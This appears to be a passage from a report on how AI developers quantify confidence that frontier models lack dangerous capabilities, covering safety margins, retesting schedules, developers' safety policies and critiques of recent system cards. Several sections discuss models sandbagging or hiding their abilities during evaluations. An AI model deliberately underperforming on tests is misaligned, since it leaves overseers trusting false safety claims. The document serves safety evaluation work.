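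Being conservative is hard because the most pessimistic prior for one question may not be the most pessimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues show that naive caution can lead to over-optimistic claims about driverless cars. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find a similar danger in records that lack detail. For example, the log of a car's safety monitor may record that the monitor made an error but not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. Even a cautious reading of such a log can make the software look safer than it is. An evaluation log that records only "failed" may mislead in a similar way, since it doesn't separate refusals and broken tools from real inability.

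The method can also handle doubts about whether tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which each test result can affect the probability of the next. In the extreme case every test gives the same result, so a thousand tests provide no more evidence than one. One example is an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but gives a 5% chance that results tend to repeat and another 5% that they tend to alternate.

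As tests without a failure accumulate, this assessor's conservative confidence in the system rises, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. The fall is due entirely to the possibility that results repeat, and the possibility that they alternate has no noticeable effect.

A simplified version for the invented testers shows how more failed attempts can lower confidence that a model is safe. Suppose they start with three beliefs:

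- There is a 90% chance that the model succeeds at an acceptable 0.1% of attempts, independently.
- There is a 5% chance that it succeeds at a dangerous 2% of attempts, independently.
- There is a 5% chance that its rate is 2% but every attempt in the test has the same result, perhaps because one tool setting decides them all.

| Failed attempts, with no successes | Confidence that the rate is the acceptable 0.1% |
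| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 93.6% |
| 300 | 93.1% |
| 1,000 | 87.1% |
| 3,000 | 47.7% |

Even an acceptable model should succeed about three times in 3,000 attempts. If it never does, the testers should start to suspect that something in the test prevents success. If they instead believe that an acceptable model never succeeds, their confidence doesn't decline but levels off at about 95%. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in the same direction for software that may have no faults. A claim that the model's success rate is exactly zero is therefore less affected by this problem than a claim that the rate is low, but the doubt about shared results still limits how confident the testers can be, as does a blind test design.

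Salako and Zhao suggest that unreliable software might pass every test because the tests are unusually easy or because the checking procedure misses failures. The equivalent problems in a capability evaluation are unusually hard exercises and a scoring script that misses successes. If a model fails even more consistently than testers expected, they should check for both problems before taking the result as reassurance.

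### Adding up the premises of an inability argument

An inability argument needs all of its premises to hold, so doubt about any of them weakens the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify confidence in the part of the cyber template by GovAI and the UK institute that covers new kinds of attack. Developers can't test for these attacks in advance and hope to catch them after release.

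The claim is that the developer could detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five and removing the model within one more. Each of these three claims has a condition attached to its evidence, and a further condition says that the three together are enough, which makes seven components. Barrett and colleagues combined them by two rules from Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases:

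- The product rule multiplies the confidences. It is correct when the components are independent.
- The sum rule adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. It gives a minimum confidence.

With illustrative confidence figures as low as 60% for some of the seven components, the product rule gave an overall confidence of about 20%. The sum rule gave a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to zero. To reach 95% overall, each component would need 99.286% under the sum rule or 99.270% under the product rule. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely difficult to achieve, and the seven components are only a fragment of a full safety case.

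The rules agree closely when every doubt is small and diverge when doubts are large. Suppose the invented testers assign a doubt of 5% to the number of attempts, 10% each to the mix of tasks, the proxies and the elicitation, and 5% to the possibility that the model hid its ability. Their confidence that all five premises hold depends on how the doubts are related:

| How the doubts are related | Calculation | Confidence in all five premises |
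| --- | --- | --- |
| No two premises ever fail together | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 60% |
| The premises are independent | Product of the confidences | 65.8% |
| The doubts overlap as much as possible | Lowest single confidence | 90% |

Barrett and colleagues describe the sum rule as assuming independence, but the minimum confidence it gives holds however the doubts are related. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) lists the rule as needing no assumption about dependence. A cautious developer who can't say how the doubts are related should therefore use 60%.

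Overlap raises the figure because a single mistake can cause several premises to fail. If the testers misunderstand how criminals work, for example, they may choose both the wrong tasks and the wrong prompts, and adding those doubts counts the misunderstanding twice. The testers can avoid this by estimating each doubt on the assumption that the earlier premises hold, such as how likely the elicitation is to be inadequate if the tasks are right. Multiplying the resulting confidences then gives the exact combined confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this reasoning to the seven-day example, where revising the safety case presupposes detection, and conclude that the product rule was the right choice there.

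Under both rules, every extra premise lowers the result, so a developer who lists 20 assumptions will appear less safe than one who leaves 15 of them unstated. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommended both rules but described the sum rule as often highly conservative. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed the rules, no longer recommend either for general use, because large arguments always get very low results that hardly reflect their structure. They still consider the product rule appropriate where each claim builds on the one before, and the five premises come close to that pattern.

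### What a separate line of evidence adds

A developer can be more confident in a conclusion when there is a second reason to believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives them 95% confidence and automatic code analysis gives them 90%. If the two methods fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

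The gain depends on the methods being independent. If the engineers are only 90% confident of that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 90% as well and get 89.5%. This seems too low, because it is below the 95% from testing alone. It makes sense if a failure of independence would discredit both methods, but if the second method merely repeated the first, the engineers would still have the 95%. In that case, giving 90% weight to the methods being independent and 10% to the second repeating the first results in about 99%.

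For the invented model, the second line of evidence might be an uplift trial. Suppose the exercises leave a 40% doubt that the criminals lack the capability, and the trial on its own leaves 30%. The combined doubt is 12% if their weaknesses are unrelated, but it could be as high as 30% if one flaw can undermine both. Overlapping doubts therefore increase the combined doubt when a developer relies on separate lines of evidence, although they reduce it when the argument needs every premise.

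This gives developers a reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from tests of behaviour. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases concentrate too much on the moment of release and treat a system as safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the case.

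The criticism applies especially strongly to inability arguments, which rest on testers failing to find a capability. A developer who removed most dangerous biology from the training data, and can document it, has a reason to expect low capability that doesn't depend on the testers' prompts. That evidence has gaps too, since filters miss documents and a model may infer what was removed, but a bad scaffold in the evaluation wouldn't affect it.

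### Whether numbers for such doubts mean anything

Nobody can measure the 10% doubt about representativeness. The testers made it up, and another team might reasonably have said 2% or 40%. But a formula turns it into a figure like 15.85%, which looks like a measurement accurate to four digits. The requirement of 99.3% per component is even more troubling, because probably nobody can distinguish 99% confidence from 99.3% by judgement.

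*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study by Graydon and Holloway, found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. It found that proponents seldom test their methods by experiment or against history, and usually present one example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer. The same criticism applies to the invented testers' calculations.

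*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and no point estimates. The reviewers considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the pieces of evidence too interdependent to combine. They also thought the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing, which a calculation can't settle.

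Decision-makers can be misled by confidence stated in words or in numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They also cite the Challenger space shuttle, where engineers had serious concerns about how the seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left those concerns out.

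A range reflects the uncertainty more honestly than a point estimate. If the doubt about representativeness is between 2% and 30%, the limit on the next attempt is between 7.9% and 35.7%. Even a range this wide is useful to a decision-maker, because it shows that the answer depends almost entirely on the judgement about representativeness and far less on the number of attempts.

The testers can also work out how much doubt would change the decision. Suppose the developer will release the model only if the limit on the next attempt is below 10%. With a bound of 1%, the total doubt has to be below 9.1%. Luck already accounts for 5%, which leaves about 4% for everything else. They don't have to decide whether the chance of sandbagging is 10% or 15%, because either figure rules out release. They only have to agree on whether the remaining doubt is above or below about 4%, which they may be able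 to do.

Sensitivity analysis extends this idea by changing each assumption in turn to see how the conclusion changes. Bloomfield and Rushby demonstrate it with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertain facts depend on which others, with probabilities attached. In their example, a faulty program had a 33% chance of passing its tests. By experimenting with the network, they traced much of the problem to doubts about the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. Requiring a specification that engineers could easily test cut the figure to 13%. They describe the probabilities as "plucked from the air", but the exercise still identified the part most in need of work. Evaluators could use a similar network to compare the benefit of improving the scoring script with that of adding tasks.

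Structured expert judgement can make the inputs less arbitrary. In a Delphi exercise, experts give estimates separately, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as the experts, so that others can inspect the reasoning and repeat the exercise. That would make an estimate easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, since models with similar training may overlook the same things.

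Developers who reject all of these numbers can still name the weakest part of their argument. The outside review of DeepMind's case recommends this when a developer can't give an overall confidence. It suggests that reviewers form their own view of the weakest part before they read the developer's. It also recommends that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Known objections to the argument should be addressed before any confidence is calculated. If an objection that would defeat the argument remains unanswered, 80% confidence in the remaining premises means very little. Barrett and colleagues treat a claim as unsupported until the developer has either refuted each such objection or accepted it as a residual doubt. They also report Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to use absolute figures with caution and mainly for less critical systems.

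Feakins and colleagues observe that most analyses in AI safety cases are qualitative, and expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier AI. They want developers to document each remaining risk and the steps taken to reduce it, and a named owner to decide whether to accept it. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve what the developer had already decided. Developers could easily use a calculated confidence this way if nobody has to defend the judgements behind it.

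The objection is persuasive against a single combined figure, but less so against using numbers to find out which doubts matter. A sensible compromise is to keep the measured parts separate from the judged ones, so that readers can replace the developer's 10% with their own estimate and see how the result changes.

### A model statement

The invented developer could write something like this after the extra tests on industrial systems:

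> The model made 354 attempts at break-ins in four task families and never succeeded. We have 95% confidence that a group of five people with moderate skill, three months and paid access to the model would succeed in fewer than 2.9% of attempts, if five conditions hold: a fifth of the group's attacks target industrial systems and the rest follow the proportions in our tests; we have not missed an important kind of attack; real attacks are no easier than our exercises; the group's odds of success are at most three times ours; and the model did not hide its ability. Five reviewers, working separately at first, put the chance that at least one condition fails between 10% and 30%. Adding the 5% chance that luck misled us, our confidence in the 2.9% figure is at least 65% on the most pessimistic estimate and at least 85% on the most optimistic. The last condition is the weakest, because we have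 not fine-tuned the model on worked examples of break-ins and so have little evidence that it did not hide its ability. We would withdraw the claim if the model began to succeed after such training, or if we found a common kind of attack that our tests left out. The claim covers the model as we serve it today, with its current tools, and not anyone who obtains the weights. Our head of security has read these doubts and accepted them by name.

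## Safety margins and repeat testing in place of exact figures

The invented developer's statement depends on guessed figures, such as the criminals' odds being at most three times the testers'. A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by acting well before test results reach the dangerous level, which leaves a gap called a safety margin. The developer doesn't need to know the exact size of each doubt if the margin is wide enough to cover them all.

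Testers should set a safety margin on a measure that rises before the model becomes dangerous. For break-ins, the success rate per step is a better measure than the share of break-ins completed. Suppose a break-in has 30 steps and the model has the same independent chance of getting through each. At 80% per step, it completes only 0.12% of break-ins, and there is a 69% chance that 300 attempts would all fail. At 90% per step, it completes 4.2%. Testers who wait for the first complete break-in could therefore still have seen none when the model's success rate per step is ten percentage points below a dangerous level.

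### Margins in score, capability and time

Suppose the developer wants to act before the criminals can reach 90% per step. The margin in score is measured in the test's own units, and it has to cover the elicitation gap and any progress the criminals could make before the developer tests again and responds:

margin in score = elicitation gap + monthly rise × (months between tests + months to respond)

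If the gap is 5 points, the criminals' result rises by 1 point a month, the developer tests every three months and safeguards take two months to build, the margin is 10 points. The developer should then act when its own testers measure 80%. The criminals' result could rise because of better tools for the released model, or because the developer ships updated versions without a full test.

A margin in capability is the same distance measured by how much a model would need to improve. Developers have measured this in effective compute, which multiplies growth in training compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If each extra point takes 20% more effective compute, 10 points take about 6 times as much. A margin in time is how long the testers' own result would take to reach the dangerous level at the current pace, which is 10 months here.

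| Invented case | Margin in score | Developer acts at | Margin in capability | Margin in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 10 points | 80% | 6× | 10 months |
| Elicitation gap of 10 points | 15 points | 75% | 15× | 15 months |
| Rise of 2 points a month | 15 points | 75% | 15× | 7.5 months |
| Tests every six months | 13 points | 77% | 11× | 13 months |
| All three changes | 26 points | 64% | 114× | 13 months |

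Faster progress requires a safety margin of more points but fewer months. If the pace doubles, a 5-point elicitation gap equals only two and a half months of progress. The developer may not notice the change. If it keeps the original 10-point margin, the criminals will reach the dangerous level two and a half months after a test result of 80%, before the next test.

All these figures assume steady progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and a large enough jump would exceed any safety margin.

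### How gaps in testing delay the warning

The formula also assumes that the tests detect progress as it happens. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when they don't. It places all dangers on one scale, y, from mild to severe. The AI model's true level at time t is y_t, and the testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeded. Tests for levels above y_t always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

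How far it falls short depends on the test sensitivity, r(y), which describes how well the tests cover each level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than a given level ŷ is:

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t

The estimate stays at or below ŷ only if every test between ŷ and the true level misses. If the sensitivity is the same everywhere, the average underestimate is about 1/r. The formula also gives a version of the rule of three, which is that the alert level must be about 3/r below the dangerous level for a 95% chance that the estimate has passed the alert level by the time the model becomes dangerous.

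On a scale from 0 to 100 where 90 is dangerous and the sensitivity is 0.3 per point, the average underestimate is 3.3 points, and the alert level should be 80 to give a 95% chance of a warning in time. If there are no tests for levels between 80 and 88, the estimate can't rise above 80 as the model climbs from 80 to 88, and by the end it is too low by an average of 11.3 points. If the model improves by a point a month, a warning set at 82 will come at least six months late. The developer would have to lower the alert level from 80 to 72 to restore the 95% chance.

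Bova and colleagues blame such failures on uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and on competition between developers, which can leave testing short of resources or stop people from acting on a good estimate. They recommend dividing effort between tests close to the models' current level and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late a warning can be.

The single scale is a strong assumption, since models sometimes master a hard task before an easier one. Bova and colleagues also concede that the distribution of the estimate will usually be hard to work out accurately. Positive controls at several known levels would help testers measure r. But if a model hides its skill in every test, r is zero throughout and no margin will produce a warning.

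### What the developers' policies require

Twelve AI developers had published safety policies when METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and capability thresholds were among the shared elements. The policies of the three largest developers are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They build in a margin in quite different ways:

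| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | An alert threshold for each critical level | A "High" level below "Critical" | No separate alert level |
| Better elicitation | Tools and computing effort like those of systems others will probably build | If a model may be sandbagging, overcome it or assume a conservative upper bound | No specific rule |
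| Retesting | Before a new model's first outside release, and for later versions that change enough to matter | During development and before deployment | A risk report every three to six months, and extra analyses for much more capable models |

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds come closest to the formula above. They are meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so the size of the margin depends on the testing schedule. The company may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for biological and similar weapons and for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as acceptable on that basis alone, so the decision to release it depends on the claim that it has not reached them.

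OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High capability level, and during development for a model at the Critical level. In AI research, High also serves as an early warning. A model reaches it when it is as valuable to every OpenAI researcher as a capable mid-career research engineer, and by then OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safeguards that Critical would require. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI tightened monitoring of its Astra model after deciding on 7 August 2026 that Astra "may" have Critical hacking skills. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it did. Because OpenAI acted before it had confirmation, Astra was under stricter monitoring more than three weeks earlier. OpenAI plans to revise the framework that defines these levels.

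Anthropic once had the most explicit margin. Its 2023 policy called for a buffer of six times the effective compute, 1% of compute for elicitation, and tests every three months. At ninefold yearly growth, the current policy's illustrative rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months, or five if the pace of progress doubled.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, match the effort expected of attackers and estimate informally how future progress would affect the results. It said evaluation science could not yet support confident predictions about the right buffer. It also extended the testing interval to six months because quarterly deadlines had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one field were not designed to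 establish the buffer, that one round finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the resulting risk minimal.

A figure that nobody measures offers little protection, so Anthropic had good reason to drop it. But outsiders could have asked whether a model was within a factor of six, and they can't check "sufficiently far" the same way. Under the current policy, which moves further from fixed limits, each report should give a reasoned account of risk. Anthropic had already taken a precaution of this kind in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but published a report on sabotage risk anyway because a crossing was becoming hard to rule out.

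GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits these voluntary policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The code's requirement to match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers is directly relevant to the first term of the margin formula.

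### Why confidence should fall near the threshold

The UK's AI Security Institute gives several reasons to trust an inability argument less as test results approach the dangerous level. Evaluators become less sure that the tests represent the real capability, that the threshold is in the right place and that the model isn't sandbagging. The model might also be unsafe below the threshold.

If the hypothetical developer has misjudged the dangerous level, and it is really 85% per step, the mistake doesn't matter for a model that scores 60%. But a model that scores 80% is only 5 points below that level, and the elicitation gap is at least that large, so the criminals may already have reached it.

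Once results fall within the safety margin, the institute expects developers to need other arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse. Such a case still depends partly on the model's inability, because the developer has to show that the model can't deliberately cause the harm on its own.

### Expiry dates

As users find better tools and prompts for a released model, the safety margin narrows even if the model never changes. Every claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore needs an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on it without a new test.

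The developer can estimate the date from the bound it has published. Suppose the bound for the criminals is 2.9%, the highest tolerable rate is 5% and better tools raise the criminals' odds of success by 10% a month. The claim then lasts for:

ln(odds at 5% ÷ odds at 2.9%) ÷ ln(1.10) = 5.9 months

If the odds grow by 20% a month, the safety margin lasts 3.1 months. That period starts when the testers settle on their methods, so a release two months later has already used up about two-thirds of it. A new tool or a sharp fall in prices could end it early.

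Anthropic's interval of three to six months is about right for these invented growth rates. Google DeepMind's explicit rule bases repeat assessments on changes in the model. The company can also respond to what it learns from monitoring after release, but better tools for an unchanged model don't automatically trigger a full reassessment.

Retesting can't make up for a missed capability once the weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies. Google DeepMind warns that users can also remove the safeguards trained into an open-weight model. Both problems arise if the weights are stolen, too.

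The margin for an open release therefore has to cover all the progress attackers might make while they find the model worth using. If that period is three years in the starting case, the margin grows to 5 + 36 = 41 points, and the developer should hold back the weights of any model that scores above 49% per step. Assuming steady gains for three years may be too pessimistic, but nobody can correct a margin that proves too small once the weights are released.

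### Arbitrary, movable and expensive margins

Margins still depend on judgement. The hypothetical developer chose 90% as the dangerous level and 5 points as the elicitation gap, and different choices could have moved the alert level by 10 points or more. Developers usually make these choices themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

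A company that sets its own alert level can also move that level when a model reaches it. Google DeepMind expressly allows this if it judges the risks acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but it dropped that limit in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously. In 2024, it turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. It has also repeatedly revised its threshold for automated AI research. In July 2026, it clarified that this threshold is not crossed if the overall pace of progress stays constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. GovAI notes that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The blog post *Anthropic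 Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the 2026 rewrite broke promises people had relied on.

Some of these changes have a reasonable explanation. Anthropic set its replication threshold before it understood the threat well, and later concluded that the capability level it had first chosen did not require the stronger safeguards. Keeping a bad threshold for consistency would not have made anyone safer. But a company under commercial pressure could give the same explanation for an unjustified change. A company could make the explanation easier to believe by publishing in advance what evidence would justify a change, and by applying any looser threshold only to later models.

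Wide margins also restrict models that are nowhere near dangerous. When all three changes apply, the alert level is 64% per step, and a model with that score would complete about one break-in in 650,000. Strict safeguards at that point would mostly inconvenience legitimate users, including people who defend networks. Precautions also take the developer's time and money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, and it paused some training for two weeks, though a real security incident was part of the reason. In November 2026, Anthropic halted general releases of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

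The developer can reduce these burdens by taking less demanding precautions first. When the model reaches 64%, the developer could start testing every month instead of every six months, which would cut the required margin from 26 points to 16 and raise the level for stricter action to 74%. If it also built the safeguards in advance, so that it could switch them on at once, the level would rise to 78%. But frequent tests can be rushed, as Anthropic found with its quarterly schedule. If rushing added more than 10 points to the elicitation gap, monthly testing would require a wider margin than testing twice a year.

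## How developers' published reports treat the uncertainty

AI developers usually publish a system card when they release a major model, and outsiders have little else with which to judge a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. To check the claim, they would need to know how many attempts the testers made, which threats the tasks covered, how the testers elicited the model's abilities and whether the model could have deliberately underperformed. The reports published in 2025 and 2026 cover some of these points in detail and others hardly at all. Developers that admitted serious doubts have often added safeguards without changing the claim.

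### When Anthropic could not rule a capability out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without claiming that it lacked the biological capability that worried the company most. The tests described in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, red-teaming by experts, long virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use. After these tests, Anthropic still could not rule out that the model gave the level of help its policy called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and it released the model with the safeguards it had designed for that level.

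Anthropic made this decision without requiring proof that Opus 4 was dangerous. Suppose the hypothetical testers' upper bound on the model's success rate is 2.9% and the highest tolerable rate is 1%. Their result shows neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe. A developer who waits for proof of danger would release the model without extra protection, but one who wants evidence of safety, as Anthropic did, would add it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes a similar decision to take precautions without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

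This rule helps only when testers can see that their result is inconclusive. If a poor scaffold makes a capable model fail every task, the result looks like clear evidence that the capability is absent, and nobody adds safeguards.

By 2026, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. It doesn't claim to have proved that they can. The disputed claim is now about the next level, CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new weapon.

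### The biology claim for Claude Mythos 5.1

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, the company judges "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of CB-2. The automated tests hardly support that judgement:

| Test | Result that Anthropic would consider notable | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
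| Two long virology tasks | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the average for experts | 0.58 |
| Designing virus DNA that evades screening | All five criteria met for all 10 viruses | Met for 1 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Passed |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |

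The model passed all but one of the tests. Anthropic plans to drop the one it failed because it doubts the scoring, which may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not. The first three tests concern CB-1 and the last two concern CB-2. Anthropic describes the last two as early indicators, necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. If that is right, failing them would have been good evidence that the model was below CB-2, but passing them does not establish whether it has reached CB-2.

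The claim therefore depends mostly on what people noticed when they worked with the model. Experts found that it produced few new ideas and over-optimistic plans, and that it sometimes misreported the literature and presented guesses as firm figures. They rated how much the model helped on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert gave a 4, and the biologists' median was 2.

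Only three experts rated the model on chemistry. Even if none of three gives the top rating, the upper sampling bound on the share of similar experts who would is 63%. Two of the three thought the model was as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it a 0. Their scenarios may have differed in difficulty, or the third may have been worse at getting help from the model. If prompting skill explains the difference, the higher ratings are a better guide to how much help a capable attacker could get, and a median would understate it.

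A planning exercise came closer to testing the threshold. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

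This is evidence that the model can replace some expertise, so it counts somewhat against the absence claim. But the exercise was so small that a grader guessing at random would have had a one in ten chance of identifying both specialist teams among the five. The specialists also may not have been among the best in the world, which is the standard for CB-2. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise didn't measure what the generalists could have done without it.

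### Doubts about elicitation in the biology tests

Anthropic's expert red-teamers mostly used an earlier snapshot of the model without the usual safety training. That snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects that it has worse judgement and calibration than the released model, the same weaknesses the company considers disqualifying for CB-2. The red-teamers may therefore have seen a less capable assistant than the released model. Anthropic says that similar weaknesses are easy to observe in the released model and that the mismatch "modestly" reduces its confidence, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

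The company also reports that better tools and prompts fix some of the failures, while the lack of new ideas persists after sustained effort. This information about the elicitation gap is useful, but it would be more useful if the company said how many people had tried, for how long and with what methods.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of this part of the card, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2 but finds that the claim relies too heavily on a few experts. It also questions the computing budget for the RNA task. The model had a million tokens, worth about $50 at Fable 5.1's price, while a scientist paid $150 to $250 an hour could spend up to three hours on the same problem. The reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources. They want Anthropic to raise the budget or show how the score changes with it.

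One result in the card hints that a larger budget would help. In a second version of the RNA task, models could read eight earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview and had 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, instead of two hours and one million. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but Anthropic changed the reading material, time and tokens together, so we can't tell which changes caused the improvement.

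Averages can also hide results an attacker would care about. Anthropic ran the RNA task eight times and compared the model's average with people's results. One of the eight attempts beat the best human at predicting how sequences behave. An attacker with a laboratory could make several attempts, test the designs and keep the best, so the best of eight represents the threat better than the average does. One success in eight also gives a very imprecise estimate of the model's success rate, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 53%.

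The biology section compares the model with people but reports no positive control, so readers can't tell whether the experts would have recognised a CB-2 model. An ordinary control is hard to find because no public model is known to have reached that level. Anthropic could approximate one by having a world-leading specialist secretly answer some of the red-teamers' questions in the model's place. If the red-teamers still gave ratings of 2 or 3, the absence of a 4 for Mythos 5.1 would be very little evidence that it lacks the capability.

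### Small steps between models

In each new card, Anthropic compares the model with its predecessor. In June 2026, it called its CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 showed "modest" gains over Mythos 5 and was still below the threshold. In November, it reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2.

Mowshowitz quotes results from exercises for Mythos 5.2 in which 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Participants also had trouble with the software and tools around it. Such problems would count as spurious failures under METR's distinction between real and spurious failures, so they are not evidence about what the model can do. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but he asks what result would have put it above and doubts that the method would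 give advance warning of a sudden change.

The objection is a good one, because if the June judgement was already close, several modest gains could carry a model over the threshold without any single comparison looking alarming. Publishing a fixed cutoff before the tests would prevent this. Anthropic set one for the virus protocols in its Mythos Preview trial and could do the same for the experts' ratings, for example by stating how many 4s would lead it to treat a model as CB-2.

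### Claims about automating AI research

Anthropic claims that its models cannot fully replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Its automated tests can no longer support this, because recent models beat the best human results on many of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had said that the model could not replace a junior researcher, up to 17% of similar staff might have disagreed, and the staff might all have been wrong for the same reason.

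For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied most on its own daily use of the model. It also reported results from CoBench, a private test that places a model at a past moment in the company's codebase and records and asks it to find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a full substitute for its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. The 85% threshold is a judgement, but because Anthropic published it, outsiders know what score would count against the claim that the model cannot fully substitute for its researchers. The biology section gives no comparable threshold for CB-2 as a whole.

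Anthropic uses an index of many benchmarks to check whether progress is speeding up. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00), and Mythos 5 scored 159.46 (95% interval 156.30 to 165.46). Anthropic calculated these intervals by recomputing the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks.

That method probably makes the intervals too narrow. Two random selections of 80% of the same benchmarks mostly overlap, so their results tend to be similar. For a simple average, the results vary about half as much as they would across entirely new sets of benchmarks, which suggests doubling the width of the intervals. Some errors affect both models equally and cancel out when Anthropic compares them. Even so, the index is a weak basis for ruling out a moderate acceleration.

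### What METR's assessments add

METR assessed the AI research skills of both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible. It also had scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, written answers to its questions and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran only a few tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task where it could measure its progress continually. It was below expert level on open-ended research and on reasoning about concepts.

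In the findings that Anthropic reprints, METR concludes that the model is "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR mainly argues that strong results on tasks with quick feedback overstate what the model could do, because real research often gives slow, costly feedback and depends on judgement. This argument supports the claim that the model lacks the capability, but METR states it tentatively and had only two tests of the skills in question.

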